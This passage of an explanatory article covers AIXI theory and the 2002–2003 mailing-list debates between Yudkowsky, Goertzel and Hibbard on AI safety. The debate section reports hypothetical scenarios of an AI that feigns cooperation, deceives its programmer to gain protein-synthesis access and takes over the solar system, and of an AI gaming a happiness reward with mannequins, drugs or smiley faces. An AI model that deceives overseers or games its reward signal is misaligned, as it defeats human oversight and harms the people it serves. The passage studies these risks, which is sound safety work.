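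Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI has no such protection. They took an arbitrary computable policy, the "dogma", and built a universal prior that makes AIXI follow it. Let ξ be an ordinary universal prior. Let ν be a world that behaves just as ξ predicts while the agent follows the dogma, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure from it. The new prior is

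$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where ε is a small positive number. It is still universal, because every computable world keeps some weight.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1. The agent gives ν about 99% of the weight and ξ about 1%. As long as the agent follows the dogma, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so its experience cannot change these weights. Departing from the dogma earns nothing if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so it is worth less than 0.01. If following the dogma is worth 0.3, the agent will follow it.

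The dogma holds only while its expected reward stays above ε. Below that, the agent may have little to lose and try something else, but a dogma that earns mediocre rewards can last forever. In Leike and Hutter's example, the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and AIXI can remain stuck with a policy that earns 1/3 per bit on average, although random guessing would earn 1/2. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this trap in prediction tasks, because a threat about the distant future has no effect on it.

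In another construction, the indifference prior, every program begins with a random string that scrambles the agent's actions. All scrambling strings have equal weight, so every sequence of actions leads to the same expected reward. An agent with a fixed lifetime then has no reason to prefer one policy over another.

These results show that bad universal machines exist, but they don't show that an ordinary programming language would produce one. Leike and Hutter considered their own machines unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One possible test is whether it can run an ordinary machine's programs with only a short compiler. The dogmatic machine passes this test, since for ε = 0.01 it needs a compiler of at most 7 bits. The reverse compiler is longer because it must contain the dogma, but a test based on its length still requires deciding which machine counts as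 ordinary. Markus Müller had earlier tried to average over machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but this failed because no stable average exists.

Work from 2026 has not removed the dependence on a starting point. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that a mixture over all universal machines gives the same class of priors as choosing a single machine. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues more generally that every prior expresses assumptions with no absolute justification, and that in this sense no prior is universal.

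Hutter's theorem about AIXI-tl holds for any universal machine, including a dogmatic one. The agent's estimates would then be valid only relative to that machine.

### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every computable world and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later proved that every other policy is also Pareto optimal.

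If a policy that always goes left earns less than a rival in one world, it earns more than that rival in another. At some point in the first world, the rival must do something different, such as going right. The second world gives the same percepts up to that point, then a reward of 1 forever to an agent that goes left and 0 forever to one that goes right. This second world is computable because its program needs to store only a finite history and one action. The same construction works for any policy and any rival.

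Leike and Hutter found a different problem with Legg–Hutter intelligence, which measures an agent by its average reward over all computable worlds, weighted by the universal prior. Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as the upper limit on this measure. But AIXI gets the highest score only if the measure and the agent use the same universal machine. With a different machine, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable policy, even one that always does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the measure uses a suitable universal machine. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, although they said it might still serve as a gold standard.

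### How uncomputable AIXI is

Some uncomputable problems are harder than others, and logicians rank them in the arithmetical hierarchy. At the lowest level, Δ<sup>0</sup><sub>1</sub>, a program can give the right answer and stop. At Δ<sup>0</sup><sub>2</sub>, a program can only give trial answers that eventually settle on the right one. Problems up to this level are called limit computable. A machine could solve them outright with an oracle for the halting problem, an imaginary device that reveals whether any ordinary program will stop. At Δ<sup>0</sup><sub>3</sub>, the machine needs a stronger oracle that does the same for programs that use the first oracle.

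In their paper on computability, Leike and Hutter proved upper limits for several versions of AIXI:

| Version of AIXI | Exact | Near-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | Δ<sup>0</sup><sub>3</sub> | Δ<sup>0</sup><sub>2</sub> |
| Infinite horizon, original definition | Δ<sup>0</sup><sub>4</sub> | Δ<sup>0</sup><sub>3</sub> |
| Infinite horizon, revised definition | Δ<sup>0</sup><sub>3</sub> | Δ<sup>0</sup><sub>2</sub> |

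An agent is near-optimal if its expected reward always stays within a chosen margin of the best possible. Requiring only near-optimality lowers the level by one because the agent no longer has to detect exact ties, which it cannot confirm by approximation.

The original definition for an infinite horizon also ignores all rewards in futures that end. This matters because the universal prior is a semimeasure, so it includes worlds that may stop producing percepts. Suppose one action earns 1, after which the world stops, while another earns 0.01 and the world continues without further reward. The original definition chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts rewards as they arrive and chooses the first. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter derived the revised definition as a special case of a more general theory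 that also covers goals other than reward.

Leike and Hutter argued that an ideal agent should be limit computable, because otherwise it could not guide practical research. The near-optimal version with the revised definition meets this requirement, and the margin by which it may fall short of optimal can shrink towards zero over time. But limit computability puts no bound on how long the trial answers may remain wrong.

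### Which notions of optimality survive

In their paper on universal priors, Leike and Hutter reviewed the standards that researchers had proposed for general agents. Several concern the gap between what the agent can expect to earn and what the best policy could earn from the same point on:

| Standard | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | No policy does at least as well in every world and better in one | Every policy meets it |
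| Maximal Legg–Hutter intelligence | Highest average reward under the universal prior | Depends on the universal machine |
| Self-optimisation | The gap closes in every world of a class, whoever chose the past actions | Impossible for the class of all computable worlds |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The gap closes in every computable world | Impossible for deterministic policies |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The gap, averaged over time, closes in every computable world | Possible, but AIXI does not meet it |

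AIXI fails the last two standards because it explores too little, and how much it explores depends on its prior. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp that meets the weak standard by exploring more. AIXI-tl is deterministic, so it can't meet the strong standard.

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) proved a result close to the strong standard. No deterministic policy can guarantee that the gap eventually stays below 1/4, on a scale where the best possible future is worth 1. Their agent, AIQI, can guarantee that the gap eventually stays below any chosen margin because it sometimes acts at random. AIQI predicts from past experience how much reward will follow each action, without modeling the world, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. For a margin of 0.1, if each reward counts 1% less for every cycle of delay, the proof allows at most one random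 action in 10,000 cycles on average.

Kim and Lee's proof requires a grain of truth, meaning that AIQI's hypotheses must include the correct prediction of its own future rewards, which depend partly on how AIQI will act. Kim and Lee satisfy this condition with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that one such oracle is limit computable. However, AIQI is not self-optimising and may fail to learn the best policy from a history in which someone else chose the actions.

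Leike and Hutter doubted that even weak asymptotic optimality is a good standard, and their reasons apply to AIQI's guarantee too. These standards compare the agent with the best policy from its current position, so an agent that has fallen into a trap where no action helps counts as optimal. To explore enough to meet the weak standard, an agent must also take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) describes a different approach by Ebtekar and Cohen, whose agent is deliberately pessimistic and explores with a mentor's guidance.

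## What did people argue about on the mailing lists in 2002 and 2003?

The mailing-list arguments of 2002 and 2003 started from Hutter's theory but soon turned to how to build a safe AI. People disagreed about AIXI itself, including whether AIXI-tl had any practical use and whether a simple task could defeat it. They also disagreed about questions that no theorem about AIXI could have settled, such as whether designers need a theory of machine morality before they build anything, how quickly an AI would improve, and whether governments should regulate its values.

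### Hutter's invitation

On 24 April 2002 Hutter invited members of the everything-list, a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist, to discuss his theory. He thought it would suit them because it assumes only that some computable probability distribution, unknown to the agent, generates the environment. The next day the computer engineer Wei Dai (2002) welcomed the subject in *Re: decision theory papers* but objected that an agent could exploit flaws in whatever process calculates its rewards.

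### Goertzel and Rogers on practicality

The next exchange took place on the AGI list, a mailing list about artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities rather than skill at one task). On 2 November 2002, Ben Goertzel, whose team was building an AI system called Novamente, wrote that the general problem of intelligence is unsolvable without infinite computing resources. James Rogers, another AI designer, asked what infinite resources had to do with it.

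Goertzel replied by citing Hutter's work. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, but he thought the exact definition hardly mattered. As long as intelligence means maximising some quantity by interacting with a changing environment, he argued, Hutter had described a program that achieves it, and the remaining problem was to reduce the time and memory it needs. Goertzel considered this highly significant, but he thought AIXI-tl was hopeless as a design because it has to try every other possible program before finding the best one.

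Goertzel overstated Hutter's theorem. He wrote that AIXI-tl would be as intelligent as any other program of the same length or shorter, within constant factors, but Hutter's guarantee covers only programs whose reward estimates have short enough proofs. Goertzel also sketched a similar but simpler system. A "metaprogram" would record the system's internal state and everything it sensed, search all programs below a length limit for the one with the highest expected score on that record, and install it as the main program. This version needs no proofs, but it lacks Hutter's guarantee.

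Goertzel also did not think the theory refuted the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who held that real intelligence depends on quantum gravity. Even if ordinary computers could achieve AGI in principle, quantum-gravity hardware might be needed to achieve it with the time and space available in the physical universe. Goertzel strongly doubted this, but he saw no mathematical way to rule it out.

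Rogers pointed out that a well-designed system can adapt to the kinds of problem it regularly meets, as people do, so it needn't be good at everything from the start. Goertzel replied that any finite system can still solve only a vanishingly small share of the problems that can be stated mathematically. Both claims can be true, but Rogers's matters more for someone building a useful machine.

Rogers also thought that Hutter had made the computing requirements look worse than they are. In a reply reproduced in the *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, he estimated that the exponent could be small enough in practice for human-level AGI on silicon chips, but he gave no calculation. In AIXI-tl as Hutter defined it, the exponent is the maximum program length *l*, and even 100 bits would make computing a single action infeasible, so Rogers's estimate could be right only for a different algorithm.

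### Could Gödel's theorem defeat AIXI-tl?

In early 2003 Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the nonprofit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), told the AGI list that he knew of a task AIXI-tl would fail. The task was physically possible, intuitively fair, and similar to important real-world situations. Reward alone would define success, so nobody could blame a failure on badly chosen goals.

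Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, tried to guess the task. He suggested showing the agent a series of mathematical statements, some of them like Gödel's, and rewarding it for each correct verdict. In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel had shown how to construct, for any suitable consistent formal system, a true sentence that the system cannot prove. Penrose had argued that people can see the truth of such sentences and computers cannot. Legg worried that his idea was "too Penrose like".

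Yudkowsky said his task was quite different, and he defended AIXI-tl against the Gödel argument. Gödel's theorem shows that if a formal system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true but unprovable in the system. The system can prove that conditional statement as well as any person can. But nobody knows for certain that the system is consistent. Mathematicians believe it because they have never found a contradiction, and AIXI-tl can learn from such experience too.

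He expected AIXI-tl to begin by judging statements with something like the rules of a standard logical system. After losing reward over a Gödel sentence, it would adopt a more complicated rule that handled such sentences correctly. Eventually it would find the examiner's marking procedure, if that procedure or a good imitation of it fitted within the limits *t* and *l*. Otherwise it would still do at least as well as a human with the same limits.

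Yudkowsky even thought that AIXI-tl would far outperform such humans. A person who had earned rewards by calling many Gödel sentences true might call the next one true out of habit. If that sentence amounted to "this person will never call this sentence true", calling it true would make it false.

The defence works if the examiner's procedure is short and fast, because a candidate program can then run it and prove a high estimate for the right answer. But Hutter did not prove enough to support the comparison with humans, since a mathematician's hunches may be excellent without any provable estimate of reward.

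Yudkowsky's own task involved a copy of the agent and a principle he called the Golden Law, under which agents that reason alike should choose as if choosing for all of them. By 20 May 2003, in *Re: Status of Superrationality*, he was referring readers of another list to that discussion.

### Silent catastrophic failure

Goertzel expected to learn about machine morality mainly by working with real systems. Yudkowsky summarised the plan as teaching a young AI through feedback on moral questions, learning about the deeper issues along the way, and trusting an informal theory to be good enough to start with. Goertzel called this almost a good summary, but said it missed how uncertain he was. He accepted that a systematic theory might be necessary, but doubted that anyone yet knew enough about AGI to write one. He believed that experiments were the way to find out. He noted that Legg was more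 hopeful about what mathematical theory could teach. Goertzel agreed that it would contribute, but thought it would become really useful only when it developed together with practical work.

Goertzel's order of work has a sensible rationale, since a theory about machines that nobody has built may describe the wrong machines. Yudkowsky replied that the plan relies on experience to reveal whether designers need a theory, and some mistakes give no warning. In what he called a silent catastrophic failure, the AI seems to learn well and behaves as its designers expect until it becomes superintelligent, then takes actions that wipe out humanity as a side effect.

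His example was a programmer who believes that all morality comes down to rational self-interest and that an AI's intelligence can grow at most linearly. The programmer builds a completely selfish AI, controls most of its information, and punishes it when it fails to cooperate. Cooperation is the AI's best strategy under those conditions, so it cooperates, and the programmer sees what the theory predicted.

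Past a certain level of intelligence, the AI works out that both of the programmer's assumptions are false. Its intelligence can grow much faster than the programmer assumed, and it would gain more by turning people into computing hardware than by trading with them. By then it also understands deception, because the programmer had to explain what cooperation guards against in order to explain the point of cooperating. So it offers a reassuring theory of how humans and AIs will grow rich together, and asks for permission to experiment with protein synthesis, supposedly to design a better antibiotic. A year later it has converted the solar system into computing hardware. Yudkowsky thought it would really take much less time, and chose a year only because Goertzel expected slower self-improvement.

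The story shows why more testing may not help. Suppose the programmer thinks the AI is equally likely to be kind or selfish. If a kind AI and a selfish AI would both cooperate in every test, a thousand successful tests would not change those odds. To learn more, the programmer needs a test in which the two would behave differently, and finding one requires some theory of how they differ.

It does not show how likely such a failure is. Goertzel agreed that it could happen, but said that nothing Yudkowsky had written supported even a rough probability. Yudkowsky accepted that nobody could prove the point formally, because the outcome depends on the mistakes people make. He based his confidence on a theory he had not published, which held that a moral AI must contain a piece of information too long to arise by chance, and that designers could get it only by transferring it from existing humans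 or by recreating human evolution in impossible detail. Goertzel could not check this theory. Yudkowsky suggested judging an expert's unexplained conclusions by the ones the expert could explain, and offered the task that defeats AIXI-tl as an example of a conclusion he could explain. A correct result about that task would be evidence of skill, but only weak evidence for a claim about all possible moral AIs.

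### AIXI as a test of intuitions

Yudkowsky used AIXI in this argument because it is completely defined. When a critic finds a flaw in an informal design, the designer can always reply that some future component will fix it. Yudkowsky complained that Hibbard had done this. He had argued that reinforcement alone would not make an AI safe, and Hibbard had answered that Yudkowsky was ignoring temporal credit assignment, the part of learning that identifies which earlier actions led to a reward. Nobody can add an unstated component to AIXI, so if a designer thinks intuitively that AIXI would be safe under a certain plan, a critic can work out from the equation what would happen.

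He also proposed that designers take any mental ability they know how to program and ask whether, and how, it would arise in AIXI. Someone who understands the ability well enough to build it should see the answer at once. By the same reasoning, a designer who cannot find the deadly features of AIXI does not know how to build safe features into another system.

Yudkowsky then challenged Goertzel to say whether he would accept it as a "practice loss" if Yudkowsky could show that Goertzel's strategy, applied to AIXI, would wipe out the human species, and that Goertzel had not noticed. Yudkowsky said that he had had such a loss himself and had changed his behavior because of it. He wanted Goertzel to admit that he was not yet ready to create an AI more intelligent than humans, but did not ask him to stop work on Novamente.

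Goertzel replied that he had not thought very hard about AIXI and was typing quickly between other tasks. He argued that what he noticed about AIXI in spare moments was little indication of what the whole Novamente team would notice in a system it understood far better. Yudkowsky answered that he had not thought very hard about AIXI either, but had spotted three fundamental differences on first reading the definition. He added that being busy does not make ignorance any less dangerous.

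Goertzel was right that a casual reading of AIXI is poor evidence of a team's competence, and Novamente might also have had safeguards that AIXI lacks. But if a training plan would fail with AIXI, its author should be able to name the feature of the other system that would make the plan work there, and Goertzel named none in his reply. This part of the argument was about what a mistake about AIXI would reveal about a designer, but the two men also disagreed about AIXI itself. Yudkowsky held that humans could easily solve some problems that AIXI could not solve even in principle. Goertzel replied that he didn't see this and didn't believe it.

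### Hibbard's critique of Friendly AI

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison took a different view in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), which he posted to the AGI list on 9 May. He also sent it to SL4, a list for discussing the singularity, the time when machine intelligence was expected to rise very quickly to very high levels. The message criticized, among other things, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length treatment of how to design an advanced AI whose goals stay good for humans. Despite his disagreements with Yudkowsky, Goertzel had called the book "the most intelligent writing about AI" he had read in many years.

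Hibbard (2003) posted a *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* that put politics first. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers rather than on researchers' desktops. Corporations would give them the goal of profit, and governments the goal of political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement could force these owners to protect everyone's interests. Hibbard argued that the institute's guidelines made this harder because they left words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken" undefined, so any wealthy organisation could interpret them to suit itself. He also objected that the guidelines defined friendliness in a way that only a superintelligent AI could work out, and didn't specify which values should guide the AI until then.

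Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied the next day that accidents worried him more than bad intentions. In his view, people who fought over an AI's values without knowing how to instil any were fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He thought anyone who did know how could just as easily choose values that represent all of humanity, and he found it hard to believe that such a person would choose anything meaner. He offered no evidence for this prediction, and Hibbard's worry about powerful owners is justified only if he was wrong. Yudkowsky conceded that his own theory was incomplete, since it still had to explain moral learning entirely in terms of physical things, the AI's sensory information and computations it could perform.

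In his answer of 11 May 2003, Hibbard argued instead that because an AI learns to satisfy its values, designers should choose those values well and otherwise ensure only that it learns and reasons accurately. The first values should be simple measures of human happiness. A baby loves its mother because of warmth, milk and smiles, and these simple values grow into a rich understanding of her as the baby learns. An AI's values would grow in the same way and change as human values changed. Its teachers would be well-adjusted people, subject to public monitoring and the kind of screening used for those who control major weapons.

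Durant Schoon, another participant, thought it safer for an AI to understand why its values were good, so that it could reconstruct them if something corrupted them. Hibbard replied on 16 May 2003 that values can come only from other values. An AI needs some standard of goodness before it can judge that a value is good, and its designers have to supply that standard. This is a sound point against anyone who hopes that reasoning alone will produce good values, but it does not show that happiness is the right value to start with.

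Goertzel thought the deeper disagreement was over speed. Gradual improvement in AI would leave time for regulation and peer review, but there might be none if one system improved itself suddenly. In a message of 26 May 2003, Hibbard accepted that speed mattered and predicted years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the singularity. He argued that regulation was the best of several bad choices, because prohibition was impossible and unregulated AI was almost certain to be unsafe.

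### Smiling faces and tiny mannequins

Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to describe one regulation in enough detail to enforce it. Hibbard's draft of 29 May 2003 applied to any machine that learns and can perform at least *N* mathematical operations per second, and he guessed 10<sup>15</sup> for *N*. The machine's only initial value would have to be human happiness. Experts in human behavior would train a program to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language, and that program's output would serve as the machine's reward. To enforce the rule, inspectors would review designs, and powerful chips would stop working if they were in a large cluster without an inspection certificate.

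The same day, Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy this value, as would a drug that kept people looking happy. The system would appear to work until it could replace humans, which made this another silent failure.

Hibbard replied on 30 May 2003 that only a crude machine reacting to immediate signals would behave like this. He argued that an intelligent one would build a model of the world and learn that lasting happiness comes from things like family, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He wrote that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and that it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

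AIXI already has the foresight that Hibbard described. It combines reinforcement learning, which Hibbard considered the essence of intelligence, with Solomonoff induction, which he had cited in support of that view. But AIXI uses its foresight only to earn reward. If the reward is the output of a program that recognises happy faces, a better model helps the agent find whatever raises that output. The agent's model may distinguish a mannequin from a person, but this will affect the agent's choice only if it affects the reward. Hibbard's example assumes that he cares about his wife and not just about the sound. The dispute was over whether an AI trained on sounds and faces would come to care in that way.

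He also pointed out that the same objection applies to any value defined by what a machine can detect, and that a vague definition creates a loophole. Yudkowsky's theory was unfinished, and he had no safe alternative definition to offer.

The two resumed the argument in June 2006, when Yudkowsky used Hibbard's early proposal as an example of failure in a draft paper. The AI now filled the world with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard called the scenario inconsistent in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), because a machine clever enough to rule the world could surely tell a smiley face from a human. Yudkowsky agreed that it could tell them apart, but said that this did not determine how it would classify them. For example, its training examples of happiness might be three human smiles, and its counterexamples dogs, cats, boats and a car. A rule that accepts only human smiles and a rule that also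 accepts smiley faces would both fit, and nothing in the examples would favor the one the trainers intended.

Hibbard answered that people mostly agree on what counts as human, and that an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do. By then he no longer wanted to fix the AI's recognition of emotion in advance, but to have the AI keep learning it from people. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, because the AI could get its agreement from tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard also proposed counting anyone who had died as maximally unhappy, so that the AI would have no motive to kill unhappy people.

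According to Hibbard's list of writings, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, he became a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in December 2012. He had criticised the institute under its earlier name. He still considered the social and political dangers of AI more serious than the technical ones.

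## Can AIXI-tl cooperate with a copy of itself?

If AIXI-tl played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, both would probably defect and earn less than if they had cooperated. In 2003 Yudkowsky cited this game as an example of a task at which a person could outperform AIXI-tl. Over many rounds the agent may learn to cooperate, though for a mistaken reason. Researchers have since designed versions of AIXI that can model their own copies correctly, but this alone does not make them cooperate in a single round.

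### The copy challenge

The task Yudkowsky had promised the AGI list can be reconstructed from his other messages and from later accounts. A person plays a game against an exact copy of themselves, and in a separate trial AIXI-tl plays the same game against an exact copy of itself. To make the comparison fair, the person's mind runs as a computer program within the same limits *t* and *l* as AIXI-tl's candidate programs. Each player cares only about its own reward. Yudkowsky expected the person to earn more than AIXI-tl, because the person can reason that the copy will think the same way. He compared AIXI's failure to being unable to recognise itself in a mirror.

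The simplest game of this kind is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* introduces it with two bank robbers in separate cells, each of whom may confess or remain silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both remain silent, the prosecutor can convict them only of minor firearms offences. With rewards in place of sentences, and "cooperate" in place of "remain silent", the game might look like this:

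| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 each | Agent 0, copy 5 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent 5, copy 0 | 1 each |

The person's win is consistent with Hutter's theorem, under which AIXI-tl is supposed to do at least as well as any program within the same limits. The theorem compares programs in the same situation, but here each player meets a different opponent, and the person wins only by playing against another cooperative person. If the person took AIXI-tl's seat and cooperated with AIXI-tl's copy, the copy would defect and the person would earn 0.

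### Two ways to calculate

The best move depends on how the player treats the copy's choice. One approach is to treat it as fixed, whatever the player chooses. If the copy cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 3*p* on average, and defecting earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*.

| Probability that the copy cooperates | Expected reward for cooperating | Expected reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
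| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 |

Defecting is better by 1 + *p*, whatever *p* is. Two players who both calculate this way earn 1 each.

Alternatively, the player can reason that exact copies in the same situation must make the same choice. This rules out the two outcomes in which the copies choose differently. Cooperating then earns 3 and defecting earns 1, so the player cooperates.

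Cooperating can be the better choice even if the two players don't always make the same move. If the opponent makes the same move with probability *s*, cooperating earns 3*s* on average and defecting earns 5 − 4*s*. Cooperating is therefore better when *s* is more than 5/7, or about 71%. At a 90% chance of matching, cooperating earns 2.7 and defecting earns 1.4.

### Why AIXI-tl defects

AIXI's world programs take the agent's actions as input and do not have to predict them. When AIXI compares cooperating with defecting, it therefore gives each world program the same weight for both actions. The choice of action is not evidence about which world the agent is in or what kind of opponent it faces.

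Suppose AIXI has learned that the opponent sits in another room and moves without seeing AIXI's choice. In the world programs that describe this, the opponent's move does not depend on AIXI's action. AIXI then performs the first calculation, with *p* equal to the share of the weight on worlds in which the opponent cooperates, and it defects.

AIXI also considers a different kind of world, in which the opponent's move depends on the agent's action and always equals it. This hypothesis can be called the mirror. If it holds a share *m* of the weight, and the opponent's move is independent in the remaining worlds, AIXI cooperates when

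$$m > \frac{1+p}{3+p}$$

The mirror needs between a third and a half of the total weight, depending on *p*. An agent that understood the two rooms would give the mirror much less, because an extra mechanism would have to carry the agent's choice to the opponent in time. An agent with no history might choose either move, depending on the universal machine.

AIXI-tl reasons the same way because it evaluates candidate policies against the same world programs. If a proof supports a cooperating policy's reward estimate in worlds where the opponent's move doesn't depend on the policy's own, the same proof would support a higher estimate for defecting, since defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. AIXI-tl therefore selects a policy that defects, unless the limits on program length and computation time prevent it.

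Predicting the copy more accurately would not help AIXI-tl cooperate. AIXI-tl is computable, so some of the world programs in the universal prior contain a working copy of it. No candidate can run such a program, because the copy needs about 2<sup>l</sup> × *t* steps for each move and the candidate has only *t*. But even if a candidate learned the copy's move in advance, defecting would earn 5 instead of 3 if the copy were going to cooperate, and 1 instead of 0 if it were going to defect.

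### The Golden Law and superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used the second calculation in 1983, when he invited 20 friends to play a Prisoner's Dilemma by post for payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0. Each made a single choice that counted against all 19 others. Hofstadter argued that perfectly rational players facing the same problem would reach the same answer, so they should compare only the outcomes in which everyone chooses alike, and cooperate. He called this superrationality. Fourteen of the friends defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. If all 20 had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

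Yudkowsky called his version the Golden Law, after the Golden Rule of treating others as one would like to be treated. Its advice to choose for all similar agents rests on the descriptive claim that similar decision processes produce correlated decisions wherever they run. This requires no concern for others, so even a completely selfish agent would cooperate with its copy to get a reward of 3 instead of 1.

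On the AGI list, Wei Dai objected that game theorists did not generally accept superrationality as a principle of decision making. He asked whether Yudkowsky had any reason to think that minds more advanced than human ones would use it. Yudkowsky answered that Dai had already stated the principle. Dai had defined the value of a course of action as an average over all possible states of the multiverse, weighting each state by the probability that it is the actual one if the agent chooses that course. A state in which one copy cooperates and the other defects has probability zero, so it does not affect the average.

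This answer depends on how one reads the "if", and philosophers distinguish two readings. In evidential decision theory, an agent evaluates an action by what it should expect to be true, given that it takes the action. An agent that learns it has cooperated should expect that its copy has too, which leads to the second calculation. In causal decision theory, an agent evaluates an action by what it would bring about. Cooperating does not cause a copy in another room to cooperate, which leads back to the first calculation. Dai's wording fits either reading, so it could not settle the dispute by itself. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky later developed with others, keeps the Golden Law's idea that the agent is choosing the output of a shared computation.

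The argument continued on another list in May 2003, when Hal Finney set out the game theorists' view. Finney accepted that cooperation may lead to a better result, but saw no contradiction in calling it irrational anyway. He compared it to Newcomb's paradox, in which a being that can foresee the player's choice offers two boxes and has arranged for the player to get more money by taking only one. The usual advice is still to take both, because the contents are already in place and the two boxes together hold at least as much as one alone.

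Yudkowsky (2003), in *Status of Superrationality*, openly disagreed with this consensus. He argued that game theorists had often been slow to recognise that a supposedly irrational form of cooperation was rational. He now stated the Golden Law as the rule that an agent should choose as if it determined the output of the mathematical object that represents its decision process, not merely the behavior of one physical machine. He added that any sane person who was not a game theorist would act as he recommended. The choices of Hofstadter's friends are some evidence against this, although they were playing against other people, not exact copies of themselves.

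Part of the disagreement disappears for someone designing an agent. A designer who installs the same program in both seats causes both moves, so the designer is choosing between two cooperators, who earn 3 each, and two defectors, who earn 1 each. Causal decision theory also recommends the cooperators here. The two sides still disagree about what the program should do once it is running, when it could gain 2 more by defecting against a copy that cooperates. The designer also needs a program that can tell whether its opponent is similar to it, because one that cooperates with everybody would earn 0 against any opponent that defects.

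### Whether the game is a fair test

In a later online discussion, a critic complained that Yudkowsky was grading minds by cherry-picked games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's paradox. The critic argued that for every game that makes a feature of a decision theory look good, there are others in which that feature is useless or harmful. Another participant replied that the Prisoner's Dilemma was hardly cherry-picked, since it is the standard introduction to problems of cooperation.

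The critic was right that losing one game proves little. Any computable agent does badly in a world that rewards only departures from its own policy, like the one in Leike and Hutter's computability proof. The copy challenge doesn't single out one agent in this way, because the payoffs depend only on the moves and every competitor meets its own copy under the same rules. But the rules do favor agents that cooperate with their copies, so the result matters only if an agent is likely to meet copies or closely related agents. Yudkowsky suspected that superrationality would be much more common among minds beyond the human level. His view has some support because programs are easy to copy, although two copies with different experiences may no longer choose alike.

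Even if it never met a copy of itself, AIXI-tl would probably encounter programs that none of its candidate policies could simulate. Anyone with enough computing power to build AIXI-tl could build other programs of similar size.

### Playing the same copy many times

In a repeated game, the agent has a chance to learn that its opponent always matches it. Suppose two copies of AIXI-tl play 1,000 rounds, and each percept reports only the other player's move and the reward. The copies begin in the same state, so they make the same first move, receive the same percept, and enter the second round in the same state. The same happens in every later round, so their moves always match and neither copy ever earns 5 or 0.

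The mirror hypothesis predicts all of this correctly. It is a short, fast world program that returns 3 if the agent cooperates and 1 if it defects. It gets the mechanism wrong, since the real opponent does not read the agent's action before moving. But an agent that gives the hypothesis enough weight will cooperate and earn 3 in every round from then on.

The agent may never discover this if it begins by defecting. After a hundred rounds of mutual defection, the record exactly fits both the mirror and an opponent that always defects. Both hypotheses predict a reward of 1 for every defection, so the record does not change their relative weights. The agent has to cooperate at least once to tell them apart.

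Whether the experiment is worthwhile depends on the number of rounds left. Suppose these are the only two hypotheses, the mirror has a share *m* of the weight, and *H* rounds remain. If the mirror is true, cooperating throughout earns 3*H*. If the opponent always defects, one attempt at cooperation earns 0 instead of 1, and the agent then returns to defecting. Never trying earns *H* in either case. The attempt pays if

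$$3Hm + (H-1)(1-m) > H, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad m > \frac{1}{2H+1}$$

With 1,000 rounds left, a share of 1/2001, or about 0.05%, is enough. The attempt would still be worthwhile if the mirror program were up to 10 bits longer than the program for a permanent defector. With one round left, the required share is a third, which matches the condition for a single game.

Once the agent has cooperated and earned 3, it can rule out an opponent that always defects, but other mistaken hypotheses remain. For example, the opponent might follow a fixed schedule of defecting a hundred times and then cooperating forever. An agent that believed this would defect again in the hope of earning 5. Its copy would do the same, and both would earn 1, which would rule out the schedule. If the moves have been irregular, describing a schedule that fits them takes roughly one extra bit per round, so after 20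 such rounds its weight relative to the mirror hypothesis has fallen by a factor of about a million.

So the copy challenge is much weaker in its repeated form. AIXI-tl may well earn as much reward as the person, and it could even keep cooperating in the final round, where defection is the standard game-theoretic choice. But this argument covers a simplified case, and no theorem guarantees the result. Other hypotheses could lead AIXI-tl to avoid experimenting, such as one in which all reward stops after the first attempt to cooperate. The copies' moves are also only sure to match if their percepts are identical. If each copy looked at a different room through its own camera, their histories would diverge, and their moves might too.

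### A hypothesis that AIXI lacks

AIXI itself can at best use something like the mirror, because none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains another AIXI. Hutter's theorem that the agent's predictions converge on the truth assumes a computable world, so it does not apply when two AIXIs interact.

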